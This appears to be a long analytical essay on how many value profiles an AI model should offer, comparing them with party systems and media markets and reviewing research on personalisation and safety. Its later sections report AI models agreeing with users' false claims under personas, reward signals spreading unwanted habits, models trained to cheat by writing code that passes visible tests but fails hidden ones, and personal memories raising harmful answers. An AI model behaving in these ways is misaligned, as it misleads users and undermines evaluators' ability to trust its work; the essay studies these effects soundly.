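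Taagepera and Grofman show that this argument depends on voters' views lying along a single line, such as left to right. Each of two parties then gains votes by moving towards the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. A third party between them is left with few voters. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the parties stand at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the centre party is the closest one only for voters between 0.45 and 0.55, so it gets 10% of the vote and the others get 45% each. When voters disagree about two or more unrelated things, usually no position beats every other, so the parties have no single position to move towards.

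The law has many exceptions. India uses plurality elections and has more than two major parties, and in Canada the two leading parties differ from place to place. Grofman (2009) writes in *Duverger's Law of Plurality Voting* that there seems to be only one truly two-party equilibrium of the kind Duverger described.

Small parties do better when each district elects several members in proportion to the votes. The number of members per district is called its magnitude. Hanretty (2022), in *Party system polarization and the effective number of parties*, cites a formula that predicts the effective number of parties in parliament from the district magnitude M and the total number of seats S:

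N = (M × S)^(1/6)

For a parliament of 150 seats, this gives 2.3 parties if every district elects one member and 5.3 if the whole country is a single district.

Neither of Duverger's effects would apply to a menu of value profiles. A preset that 2% of people choose can serve them as well as one that 60% choose, so nobody has to abandon a favourite because it is unpopular. The provider could still create a similar pressure by removing options that few people use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some countries deny seats to parties that win less than a set share of the national vote, often 5%. A 5% rule on the invented menu would remove all four presets and send a tenth of users back to the default, even if they were all happy with their choice.

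### One more party than there are issues

Taagepera and Grofman propose a rule of thumb for the number of parties a country will have:

N = I + 1

Here I is the number of issue dimensions, or lasting conflicts between parties, such as those over economic policy, religion or the interests of town and country. With one dimension the rule gives two parties, so Duverger's law becomes a special case. With two dimensions it gives three parties, which could hold stable positions at the corners of a triangle if large groups of voters clustered there. Taagepera and Grofman think this is unlikely in practice, and they offer no mechanism to explain the rule in general. Geometry may be part of the explanation, since each new dimension adds only one corner, from the two ends of a line to the three corners of a triangle and the four of a triangular pyramid.

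They tested the rule on 22 democratic systems between 1945 and 1980, counting France twice because it changed its constitution. The political scientist Arend Lijphart had scored each system on seven possible dimensions, giving a full point for an important conflict and half a point for a moderate one. These are some of the results:

| Country | Issue dimensions | Parties predicted | Effective number of parties |
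|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Austria | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Denmark | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Japan | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Switzerland | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Norway | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The straight line that best fits all 22 systems is N = 0.834I + 1.264, which is close to the rule, and the correlation is 0.75. The rule's prediction is within one party of the actual number in 20 of the 22 cases, and its average error is 0.6 of a party. But most of these countries had between two and five parties, so guessing the overall average of 3.4 for every country would give an average error of only about 0.8.

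The rule may also be circular, because Lijphart counted a conflict only if it divided the significant parties. Taagepera and Grofman reply that the rule could still fail under this definition, since a country with I dimensions, each with two sides, could have anywhere from two parties to 2^I. They imagine a Cyprus where ethnicity and religion coincide, so that Orthodox Greeks and Muslim Turks need only two parties. In their imagined Switzerland, German and French speakers each divide into Protestants and Catholics and could support four. This shows that the rule isn't true by definition, but it doesn't establish the direction of influence, since parties may keep a conflict alive as well as arise from it. Countries with many dimensions also tend to have districts with several members, which makes it hard to separate the effect of dimensions from that of district size.

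Applied to AI, the rule would suggest six profiles for five contested values. But it is a poor guide to how well those profiles would fit people, because Taagepera and Grofman counted the parties that compete successfully and did not measure how well those parties suit their voters. Six parties could each take extreme positions on all five issues, leaving most voters far from any of them. This is why the rule's figure differs so much from the earlier calculation, in which halving the distance between people and their nearest profile on five separate values takes about 32 times as many profiles.

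The contrast between Cyprus and Switzerland is more useful. If nearly everyone who stresses family duty also stresses tradition, one preset can cover both, but if the two are unrelated, that preset will suit many people badly. *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe* points out that the lines of conflict in European politics are neither perfectly correlated nor completely independent, so researchers go wrong if they treat them as one dimension or simply add them up. A provider would have to measure how far people's values overlap to know how many dimensions its menu has to cover.

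A new political conflict does not always require a new party. Stoll (2010) found that new parties played less of a role than expected in bringing new conflicts into politics. An established party can take a position on a new question, and a provider could likewise add positions on a new dispute to its existing presets instead of writing a new preset.

### How much do a few more parties help?

The best evidence on the trade-off between few and many parties comes from Carey and Hix (2011), in *The Electoral Sweet Spot*, who studied 609 elections in 81 countries between 1945 and 2006. They used two measures of how well a parliament and government represent voters. One is disproportionality, the mismatch between votes and seats:

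√(½ Σ (vᵢ − sᵢ)²)

where vᵢ and sᵢ are party i's percentages of votes and seats. If three parties win 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes but 60%, 35% and 5% of the seats, the score is 15. The other is the distance on a left-right scale between the median voter and the median party in government, or in parliament if the government lacks a majority.

Two further measures capture how easily voters can hold a government to account: the effective number of parties in parliament and the number of parties in the cabinet. Carey and Hix count more parties as worse on both. They then looked at how all four measures changed with district magnitude, using the median district in each country. Average disproportionality fell quickly at first:

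| Members elected by the median district | Average disproportionality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 5.3 |
| 7 to 10 | 4.6 |
| 11 to 20 | 3.5 |
| More than 20 | 3.0 |

After controlling for wealth, inequality, ethnic divisions, colonial history and other factors, Carey and Hix found that districts of four to six members achieved about three quarters of the possible reduction in disproportionality. These districts also achieved over 80% of the possible reduction in the distance between voters and governments, although those data covered only 22 countries. In exchange, they produced roughly half of the largest increase in the effective number of parties and less than a third of the largest increase in cabinet size. Going from one member to about five added roughly one effective party to parliament and half a party to the cabinet.

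Carey and Hix call districts of four to eight members the "sweet spot", but the chance of doing better there than the median election on all four measures peaked at just over 10%, with a wide margin of error. The chance of doing so on one measure of each kind was around 40%. Few countries change their district sizes much, so most of the evidence comes from comparing different countries, and the effect on cabinet size disappeared in comparisons within countries. When Labbé St-Vincent, Blais and Pilet (2016) tested the idea in laboratory elections in Brussels and Montreal, moderately sized districts were only slightly more likely to give a good result on both proportionality and the number of parties, and the chance remained low.

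The "four to eight" figure counts seats in a district, so it can't be used as a number of presets. The diminishing benefit of each added seat is more relevant. Most voters support a few fairly large parties, so a system that represents those parties in proportion to their votes is already close to proportional overall, and further seats mainly help parties with little support. A provider should see the same pattern if a few profiles suit most people. But if people's values vary along many unrelated dimensions, as the studies of raters suggest they sometimes do, the first few presets will suit far fewer people.

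### Can a ballot be too long?

Carey and Hix also expect large districts to overwhelm voters. They cite the psychologist George Miller's well-known claim that people's ability to clearly distinguish options along one dimension drops sharply at about seven. They reason that most voters in a district with two to six members can rank the parties and tell which ones have a chance, but that voters in a district with more than ten can't easily do either and so tend to back their first choice whatever its prospects.

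The election data don't directly test this argument for why the sweet spot exists. Parties also differ in many ways at once and have familiar names, so seven parties should be easier to tell apart than seven shades of grey.

Studies of long candidate lists are more relevant to whether a menu can offer too many options. Under open lists, voters choose individual candidates as well as a party, and in a large district they can face a confusing number of candidates. Chang and Golden, cited by Carey and Hix, found that open lists were associated with less corruption than closed lists where districts averaged fewer than ten members, but with more corruption where they had over twenty. One explanation is that voters can monitor a handful of candidates but not dozens. Countries with large districts differ in other ways too, so the length of the list may not be the cause.

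A long menu of value profiles should do less harm than a long ballot. A user who chooses badly can switch in seconds, while a voter has to wait years for another election. Users also don't have to guess what millions of others will choose, as voters do when they want to back a winner. But the daughter still has to work out what each preset would change. If she misjudges "family duty", she may never find out, because no newspaper will report on the advice she gets from it.

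### Do more parties divide a country?

A country with two parties can be more divided than one with eight. On a left-right scale from 0 to 10, two equal parties at 0 and 10 are as far apart as possible, while five parties between 4 and 6 barely disagree. Dalton (2008) argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the number of parties and too little to how far apart they stand. Dalton measured that distance from voters' perceptions in more than 50 elections and concluded that it can vary almost independently of the number of parties.

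Curini and Hino (2012), in *Missing Links in Party-System Polarization*, reached a similar conclusion from 67 elections in 33 countries. They found that neither the number of parties nor the electoral system explained much about how far apart parties stood, but expectations about forming coalitions did. According to Hanretty's summary, having more parties was associated with more polarisation where one party usually governed alone, and with less where coalitions or minority governments were normal.

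Hanretty argues that the number of parties does matter, and that earlier studies missed it partly because they looked for a straight line. The proposed formula is

polarisation = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + 1/√2)

where polarisation is the spread of party positions, weighted by size and scaled so that the typical spread across all parties in the data is 1. The reasoning comes from sampling. A single party has no spread at all, and a few parties drawn at random from a wide range will usually understate that range. The formula gives 0.59 for two parties, 0.74 for three, 0.85 for five and 0.93 for ten, so most of the increase comes early.

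Hanretty acknowledges that parties do not choose their positions at random, but the curve fitted the average pattern in four large datasets fairly well. It explained only 6% to 32% of the variation between elections. Dalton is therefore mostly right about any particular country, because the number of parties it has is a weak predictor of how far apart they are.

These studies all measure how far apart the parties are, not how divided the public is. A menu of value profiles is supposed to contain different options, so profiles that are further apart would be harmful only if they changed how people think or treat each other.

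### Do voters with more parties dislike each other less?

Affective polarisation is closer to the harm at issue. Gidron, Adams and Horne compared the United States with 19 other Western countries in *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective* (2020). They found that dislike of political opponents has grown faster in the United States than in most of the other countries, but is not extreme. Dislike was stronger where unemployment and inequality were high, where political leaders clashed over cultural issues such as immigration, and where electoral rules favoured large parties.

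*How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities*, a working paper by the same researchers, gives the figures from national election surveys between 1996 and 2015. The researchers averaged how each party's supporters rated the other parties, weighted by party size, on a scale where 5 is neutral and 10 is the most intense dislike. The average across the 20 countries was 6.25, with the Netherlands at 5.03, the United States at 6.69 and Spain at 7.34. Moving from fairly small to fairly large districts (from one standard deviation below the mean to one above) was associated with a drop of about half a point, after controlling for unemployment, inequality and the distance between parties.

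The researchers make no causal claim, so their findings do not establish that more options make people kinder. Less hostile societies may have chosen more proportional rules, and the countries hardly changed their rules during the period, so the researchers could not compare hostility before and after a change. The 2020 book and the working paper also compare electoral rules rather than the number of parties. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* describes a newer dataset covering 92 countries and 49 years, which may allow better tests.

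The measure may also understate dislike in countries with many parties. Someone who rates their dislike of their main rival at 8 and of two friendly parties of the same size at 4 averages 5.3, although they dislike the rival as much as an American who rates the only other party at 8. When Gidron and colleagues compared just the largest centre-left and centre-right parties, the United States was slightly below average for dislike, so the choice of measure can change a country's ranking.

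If proportional systems do make people kinder to their political opponents, coalition government is a likely reason. *The Way we Were* links a history of governing together to less hostility between parties' supporters. Leaders who may need each other after the next election have a reason to be polite, and their voters may follow. The presets on an AI menu, such as "family duty" and "personal autonomy", don't form coalitions, so a provider can't count on a longer menu to make its users any friendlier.

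Researchers also disagree about how many camps are most dangerous. Kaftan and Bormann explain in *Polarization, Fragmentation and Deconsolidation* that the political scientist Giovanni Sartori worried about large numbers of parties with deep disagreements, while according to recent studies the greatest danger comes from two groups of equal size. If the recent studies are right and the result carries over to AI, a menu of two opposing presets could be more divisive than a menu of six.

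### What changes when nobody has to govern?

Much of the case against having many parties comes from the fact that parties compete to make a single set of decisions that binds everyone. A parliament can pass only one budget, so its parties have to agree on one, and people who voted for the losers pay the same taxes as everyone else. Carey and Hix cite research showing that coalitions find it harder to change existing policy and that they tend to spend more because each partner wants money for its own priorities. Voters also struggle to decide whom to blame when several parties share power.

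AI profiles avoid nearly all of these drawbacks. The daughter can use "family duty" while her neighbour uses "personal autonomy", and neither has to negotiate. Only the representation half of Carey and Hix's trade-off applies to AI profiles, so their reasons for stopping at a moderate number do not. Any upper limit on the number of profiles has to come from the effort of choosing, the cost of testing and the harm to other people.

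Comparing presets to parties also makes the presets look more independent than they are. Rival parties write their own programmes, criticise each other and lose votes if they drift away from their supporters. One company writes every preset on its menu, so if its "family duty" preset misrepresents people who believe in family duty, there is no rival author on that menu to point this out. Parties and presets can also face opposite pressures. Two parties competing for the median voter can move towards the centre, while a company that wants its presets to look different has a reason to make them differ more.

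Of the problems that parties cause, party loyalty may be the most likely to arise with AI presets too. Many people treat their party as a group they belong to, and come to dislike the other group even when they agree with some of its policies. A preset seems less likely to inspire such loyalty, though, because nobody else can see it and changing it takes seconds. Its name could also matter. People may already identify with the label "conservative", and in the experiment with two fact-checking chatbots, most people picked the one that matched their politics. A name like "family duty" is less tied to one party because it appeals to people in several. Nobody seems to have tested whether users of one preset come to look down on users of another.

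Shared facts are also at risk. Party leaders make many of their claims in public, where opponents and journalists can challenge them, but an assistant gives its advice in private. If one preset tends to exaggerate the dangers of care homes, the people who could correct its claims may never see them.

Some people with different profiles will still have to make decisions together, as parties do in coalition talks. The daughter and her brother, for example, must make a decision about their father. They can bargain over how much each of them owes him, but agreeing will be much harder if their assistants have also given them different figures for his risk of another fall.

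## What does each extra profile cost in training and safety?

The daughter and her brother can count on getting the same figure for their father's risk of another fall only if every profile follows the same rule on accuracy. Ensuring this takes work, because training a model for one profile can change how it behaves in the others, and a profile can weaken the shared rules for the people who use it. Most of the evidence comes from tone profiles and from personal details added to a prompt.

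### How one style's habit spread

OpenAI traced a case of the first problem to ChatGPT's Nerdy style. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed a few odd mentions of creatures in its answers and asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases seemed harmless, and OpenAI found the source only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

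The Nerdy style's 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Comparing mentions per response inside and outside the style gives

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so goblins were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The cause was a reward signal OpenAI had used to teach the model the Nerdy style, which scored answers on how well they fitted that style. When the company compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the signal tended to score the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This was unintended, but the style's instructions asked for playful language, and creature metaphors presumably counted as playful.

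This explains the goblins in the Nerdy style but not in other styles, because the reward applied only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI therefore tracked training samples with and without those instructions. As goblin mentions rose in the Nerdy samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in the others. If the share of samples mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 10% with the Nerdy instructions, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.1% without them. That rate is still low, but it would affect many responses because nearly all of ChatGPT's output comes from the other styles.

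Reused training data can keep such a habit going. Companies often train a model, or its successor, to imitate some of the model's own answers. When the reward makes goblins more common, some answers that mention them become training examples, and a model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily. Its answers may then supply the next set of examples. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

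The Nerdy profile produced one response in forty, but its habit of mentioning creatures persisted in a later model for all users after OpenAI retired the profile. OpenAI also dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy style, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex.

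### Would values spread in the same way?

Mentions of goblins are easy to count by searching for the word. Suppose OpenAI had trained a "family duty" preset instead, and its reward had slightly favoured answers that praise sacrifice. The default might also have started praising sacrifice to people who never chose the preset, and searching for a single word would not have revealed the change.

The Nerdy case can't show that this would happen, because the habit was only verbal. OpenAI also reports no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on two small open models. They trained 120 copies, each on one of four habits under one of 15 prompts, and checked whether the habit appeared under other prompts. One habit was mentioning goblins. Another was sycophancy, which they trained with examples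 that praised users for correct arithmetic answers and tested by checking whether the model would also confirm wrong ones. A third was cheating at programming by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

These are the rates for one set of models, averaged over three training prompts:

| Habit | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% |
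| Confirming wrong answers | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Cheating on tests | 78.0% | 27.0% |

Some of the sycophancy and cheating may predate the training, so the last column probably overstates how far they spread. Both affect the substance of an answer, though neither is a value like family duty, and there is no sign here that such habits spread less than verbal ones.

Oddly, the goblin habit hardly spread to other prompts, even when Zhao and colleagues trained it under the opening line of OpenAI's real Nerdy prompt. Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training changes this persona if the training prompt keeps the model close to its default state. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. Habits spread more widely when this distance was smaller, with correlations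 of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models. If the same is true of large models, habits trained under a sober "family duty" preset that sounds much like the default could spread more than those trained under a theatrical style such as Cynical.

Earlier training also mattered. When the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no special prompt, and then trained it to be sycophantic under a different prompt, the gap in sycophancy between that prompt and the others shrank from 21 points to 7. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, which may be why goblin mentions spread to other prompts in OpenAI's models but mostly didn't in the laboratory.

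### Does training on personal preferences weaken safety?

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used three datasets to compare eight personalised and non-personalised methods of predicting which answers people prefer. In the first dataset, five people chose between summaries of Reddit posts and mostly agreed. The second used eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people. The third simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style, who nearly always disagreed. Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can introduce up to 20% "safety misalignment".

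To measure this, they took a reward model that already favoured safe and well-reasoned answers, trained it further on users' choices, and gave it a benchmark of paired answers called RewardBench. The safety score is the share of safety-related pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. The paper's detailed results give it for three of the methods:

| Reward model | Reddit summaries | Reward models as users | Opposite tastes |
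|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| One model, pooled choices | 87% | 83% | 70% |
| One model, given each user's ID | 93% | 83% | 70% |
| A separate model per person | 93% | 88% | 82% |

The headline warning is therefore somewhat misleading. The biggest safety loss, 22 points, occurred in two models. One was not personalised, and the other received each user's ID but failed to learn from it. Both predicted the choices of users with opposite tastes about as well as chance, so the safety loss brought no benefit. Separate models for each user lost 10 points on the same data and predicted 66% of choices correctly. Contradictory training data seems to have done more damage than fitting a model to one person.

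This favours profiles, since sorting people with conflicting preferences into separate profiles may protect safety better than pooling them. But 10 points is still a large loss. The users in that dataset differed only in matters close to tone, and the tests covered a small, old model that scores answers rather than a chatbot that writes them.

The weakest prediction method was showing the model three of a person's past choices. Its accuracy stayed close to chance on all three datasets, while the best method reached 86% on the users with opposite tastes.

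### Personas and false claims

A provider can avoid separate training by writing a preset as instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Training for one preset then can't leak into the others, but the instructions may still weaken the shared rules. *The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite, which it describes as strongly and weakly aligned, respectively. Each model was given no persona, one of five personas based on the "Big Five" personality traits, or a sceptical persona that questions assumptions and points out flaws. In the sycophancy test, a user confidently stated something false, and the model could correct the user or agree.

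Claude agreed with false claims 15% of the time under every condition except the neurotic persona, where it agreed 20% of the time. Nova Lite agreed 30% of the time with no persona. That rose to 35% with the agreeable persona, 40% with the conscientious one, 45% with the open and neurotic ones, and 50% with the extraverted one. The sceptical persona reduced it to 5%. Surprisingly, agreeableness raised Nova Lite's agreement the least of the five traits. The researchers suggest that any persona that encourages enthusiasm or engagement makes a model less likely to resist a false claim.

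They call the minimum alignment that a model keeps under any persona its "alignment floor", and they propose a simple test for it:

range = highest sycophancy rate − lowest sycophancy rate

Personas are safe to offer if a model's range is below 10 points. Claude's range was 5 points and Nova Lite's was 45, although 25 of those points came from the sceptical persona improving the model.

The evidence for this is weak. Each rate comes from 20 questions, so a single answer moves it by 5 points, and two answers could take Claude across the 10-point limit. Three errors in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The rise from 30% to 50% on Nova Lite could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The fall to 5% has a p-value of 0.046 in a one-sided test but about 0.09 in a two-sided one. Zhang and colleagues argue that five personas would all raise sycophancy by chance only 3.1% of the time.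 That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although all five use the same baseline. If Nova Lite happened to do well with no persona, every persona would look harmful.

A larger study also found that tone instructions can reduce accuracy. In their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) prompted two models to be warm instead of training them to be. The models' error rates rose by up to 12 and 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs, but the effect varied more between models and tasks than it did after training.

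### When the system knows the user

Claude's apparent immunity doesn't extend to descriptions of the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile with ten attributes (such as age, job, health and preferences), memories of earlier conversations, or both. Another AI model scored their resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100. With a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 49.0 to 1.2 and GPT-5.4's from 76.2 to 10.3.

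The two results can both be right. The personas described how the assistant should behave, while the profiles described what the user would like to hear. Zhang and colleagues counted agreement with false statements, whereas the larger study also penalised a model for leaving a neutral position and adopting the user's preference. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Switching sides is a failure on a factual question, but it may be what the daughter wants from a value profile on the care home question. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the changes they measured could be desirable, depending on the use.

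The result of their test of practical advice is harder to excuse, because tailoring the advice to a person left out options that would have suited that person. They listed the options that would be useful to each simulated person and checked how many the model mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 86% of them without a profile and 40% with one. If the profile includes the daughter's full-time job, for example, an assistant might suggest care homes and never mention paid help for part of the week.

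Personal details can also make a harmful request look innocent. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, connected five models to five memory systems filled with harmless conversations about work, hobbies and plans. The rate of harmful answers rose in every pairing, with relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. For GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%. The rise was largest when the memories matched the subject of the request. If an assistant remembered that the daughter pays her father's bills, a request to get into his bank account without his knowledge might look like part of caring for him.

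Systems that stored detailed episodes generally did worse than one that stored more abstract notes. A value preset contains no episodes from anyone's life, so it should avoid most of this problem.

### How testing grows

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as settings are added. OpenAI's seven ChatGPT styles and four three-level controls make 567 combinations. An eighth style would add 3⁴ = 81 more, while a fifth three-level control would triple the current total to 1,701. Adding a choice of five value profiles to the current settings would make 2,835.

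To have an 80% chance of detecting a setting that doubled the rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 2%, OpenAI would need about 2,300 answers from each setting. Each test of each new model would therefore require 16,100 answers for the seven styles alone, or 1.3 million for all 567 combinations. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had also added tests covering users who show signs of delusions or mania and users who become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

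Computers can produce and grade millions of answers, so interpreting the results is the harder part. At the usual 5% threshold, 567 harmless settings would trigger about 28 false alarms on every test, and somebody would have to investigate each one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more answers to detect real problems.

Software testers often save effort by checking every pair of options instead of every combination. Pairing each of the seven styles with each of a control's three levels takes at least 21 settings, and 21 well-chosen settings cover every pair on the menu. Testing only these 21 would miss problems that appear only when three options combine. A provider also can't safely skip the settings that sound harmless, or rely on results from an older model. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.006) between the effects of personas on their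 two models, though many of those effects were close to zero.

A short menu of value presets is much easier to test. Eight presets need about 18,400 answers per test under the same assumptions, and a menu as small as PALM's portfolios would need fewer.

Per-user tuning has no list of settings to work through. Even if the ten attributes in the profiles that Wang and colleagues used had only three possible values each, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 profiles, before counting anything that users write themselves. A provider can only test a sample. If it checked 3,000 randomly chosen users and found no failures, it could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about

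3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Even if tests on a sample of individually tuned profiles showed that at most 0.1% were unsafe, up to 100,000 people on a service with 100 million users could have an unsafe assistant. The results would also go out of date, because a tuned system can change after every conversation, while a preset stays the same until the provider updates it. Testing real users' profiles also means looking at their private information, and invented profiles may miss the combinations that cause problems.

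### Can shared rules contain the cost?

A provider might reply that it could train the shared rules once, protect them while it adds profiles, and test them separately, instead of treating each profile as a new product.

The best support for this comes from a remedy that Zhao and colleagues tried. While training a habit under one prompt, they also compared the model's answers under the default prompt with the original model's answers and penalised any difference. When they trained two models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% in one model and from 50% to 6% in the other, without weakening the habit under the training prompt. Cheating under other prompts fell from 70% to 11% in the first model, but only from 87% to 25% in the second. In a separate experiment, where a model discovered how to cheat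 on its own during reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept most of the improvement in real programming skill.

So a provider can probably stop most of a profile's training from leaking. But these were small models, and a quarter of answers is far too many if the leaked behavior is dangerous. The penalty also preserves the default's behavior, including its faults.

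Adding a safety rule as an instruction looks less reliable. Zhang and colleagues suggest placing a sceptical instruction underneath whatever persona the user picks, but they did not test the combination. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, and it still accepted 26% of them when instructed to refuse. The original model accepted none by default but 76% when instructed to accept everything, so its safety training offered only a little protection against a bad profile.

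Having the model check itself helps in some cases. Guo and colleagues reduced harmful answers by making the system look for memories that made a request seem legitimate and then reconsider. Wang and colleagues had models ask themselves whether they needed the user's profile before answering. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personal remarks from Claude Haiku 4.5, raising its score from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. But GPT-5.4-mini regained only about a third of the resistance to sycophancy it had lost through personalisation, with its score rising from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information.

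The idea of testing the shared rules separately has the weakest support. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more factual errors than the originals, and the gap widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad. But the warm models did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and refused harmful requests about as often, so a provider that ran only those tests would have approved them. To catch these errors, a provider has to test accuracy inside each profile, with questions from people who are upset or mistaken, as the daughter might be on the night after her father's third fall.

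## Can rival products supply the variety instead?

A provider that finds extra profiles too expensive to test could keep one default and let people who dislike it use a competitor's product. If five companies each offer a different outlook, the daughter has five profiles to choose from, even though no product has a menu. The right number for one product therefore depends partly on what its rivals offer, and on whether competition makes their products more different or more alike.

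### Three radio stations and one minority

Economists first studied this question in broadcasting. In 1952, Peter Steiner published a model in which radio stations choose what to broadcast. Suppose 80 listeners want music, 20 want talk, and three rival stations each pick one kind of programme. If all three play music, each gets about 27 listeners. A station that switched to talk would get only 20, so none switches and the talk listeners get nothing. A company that owned all three stations would put talk on one of them and reach all 100 people, because a second music station would only take listeners from its first.

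Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, explain the model's assumptions. Listeners switch off if they can't get their favourite kind of programme. Stations want the largest possible audience, which makes sense if every listener brings in the same advertising money and nobody minds the adverts. The model also assumes that each station broadcasts one kind of programme, and that listeners split evenly between stations of the same kind.

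More stations can reverse the result. If n stations all play music, each gets 80/n listeners, and talk becomes the better choice once 80/n falls below 20. With five stations, each would get only 16 listeners by playing music, so one switches to talk. Smaller minorities need more stations, and a group of 5 listeners in 100 gets its own programme only when there are twenty.

The result can also reverse if people accept a second choice, as Beebe pointed out in 1977. Suppose 40 listeners prefer sport, 35 prefer drama and 25 prefer news, but all of them would listen to a quiz if nothing better were on. A single owner can broadcast only the quiz and keep all 100 listeners. If three rivals all broadcast the quiz, each would get about 33 listeners, and any of them could get 40 by switching to sport. They end up with sport, drama, and either news or the quiz, so competition supplies more variety than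 the single owner. Cunningham and Alexander (2002), in *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising*, summarise Beebe as concluding that the best market structure depends on what people prefer and how many channels there are.

Later economists questioned how these models treat money. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Public Goods*, object that the models fix the amount and price of advertising in advance, although advertising revenue determines which programmes are worth making. According to Anderson and Gabszewicz, subscriptions can help people whose tastes advertisers neglect, but when advertising is weak, rivals that charge subscriptions may choose programmes that are too extreme in order to avoid a price war.

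Steiner's argument applies to both tone and values, but it assumes that each product offers only one profile, and a single AI assistant can offer several. In the example with 80 and 20 people, the first of three rivals to add a preset for the minority could gain all 20 of those users without losing any of its 27. If the other two copied it, each of the three would end up with about 7 of the 20. A company should therefore add the preset whenever those users bring in more than the preset costs to write and test.

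Beebe's version may describe AI users better, since most people seem to accept a default whether or not it is their favourite. If so, a dominant provider has little to gain from offering several value profiles, and more of the variety has to come from rivals.

### When providers have their own interests

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which providers want to influence what their users do. A drug company that runs a medical assistant, for example, may want doctors to prescribe its products. In the paper's model, every provider first commits to a way of answering. Each user then picks one provider, decides what to ask and acts on the answers.

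The main result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Let Fⱼᵢ be how much provider j likes what user i does. The condition has two parts:

provider j's benefit = Σᵢ λⱼᵢ · Fⱼᵢ + a constant

user i's benefit = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · Fⱼᵢ + a constant

The weights λ and w can't be negative. The first equation means that a provider's interest in one user's decision doesn't depend on what other users do. The second means that each user's interests are a mixture of the providers' interests, even if no single provider shares them.

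Suppose provider A leans towards keeping the father at home and provider B leans towards a care home. Both know more than the daughter about how each option would turn out, and her benefit is the sum of theirs:

| Decision | Provider A | Provider B | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home without help | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Home with paid help | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Care home | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Neither provider's favourite option is best for her. But if slanted advice led her to choose the care home, A could give her the full facts about paid help, and she would switch to A, raising A's benefit from 0 to 0.8. If she were keeping her father at home without help, B could gain in the same way. Only when she chooses paid help can neither provider gain by making her a different offer.

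Collina and colleagues prove this in general for providers that can treat each user separately. Whenever the market settles, every user does at least as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the competing providers share. If the two equations hold only roughly, the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

Without personalisation, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose there are two providers and two users, and each provider wants to inform a different user but cares twice as much about keeping the other one ignorant. If the providers can answer users separately, each user has one provider with a reason to help. If they must give everyone the same answers, informing one user means informing both, so each provider prefers to stay silent as long as the other does, and neither user learns anything. This outcome isn't inevitable, because if both providers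 were fully honest, neither would gain by hiding information that the other would still reveal.

A provider can avoid this problem by first asking which type of user it is talking to and then answering accordingly, so it doesn't need to build a profile of anyone. Users in the model have no reason to lie. This is close to a declared menu of value profiles. The guarantee is slightly weaker because the question uses up a turn of the conversation, and it requires the stronger condition that each provider's benefit be a mixture of its users' benefits.

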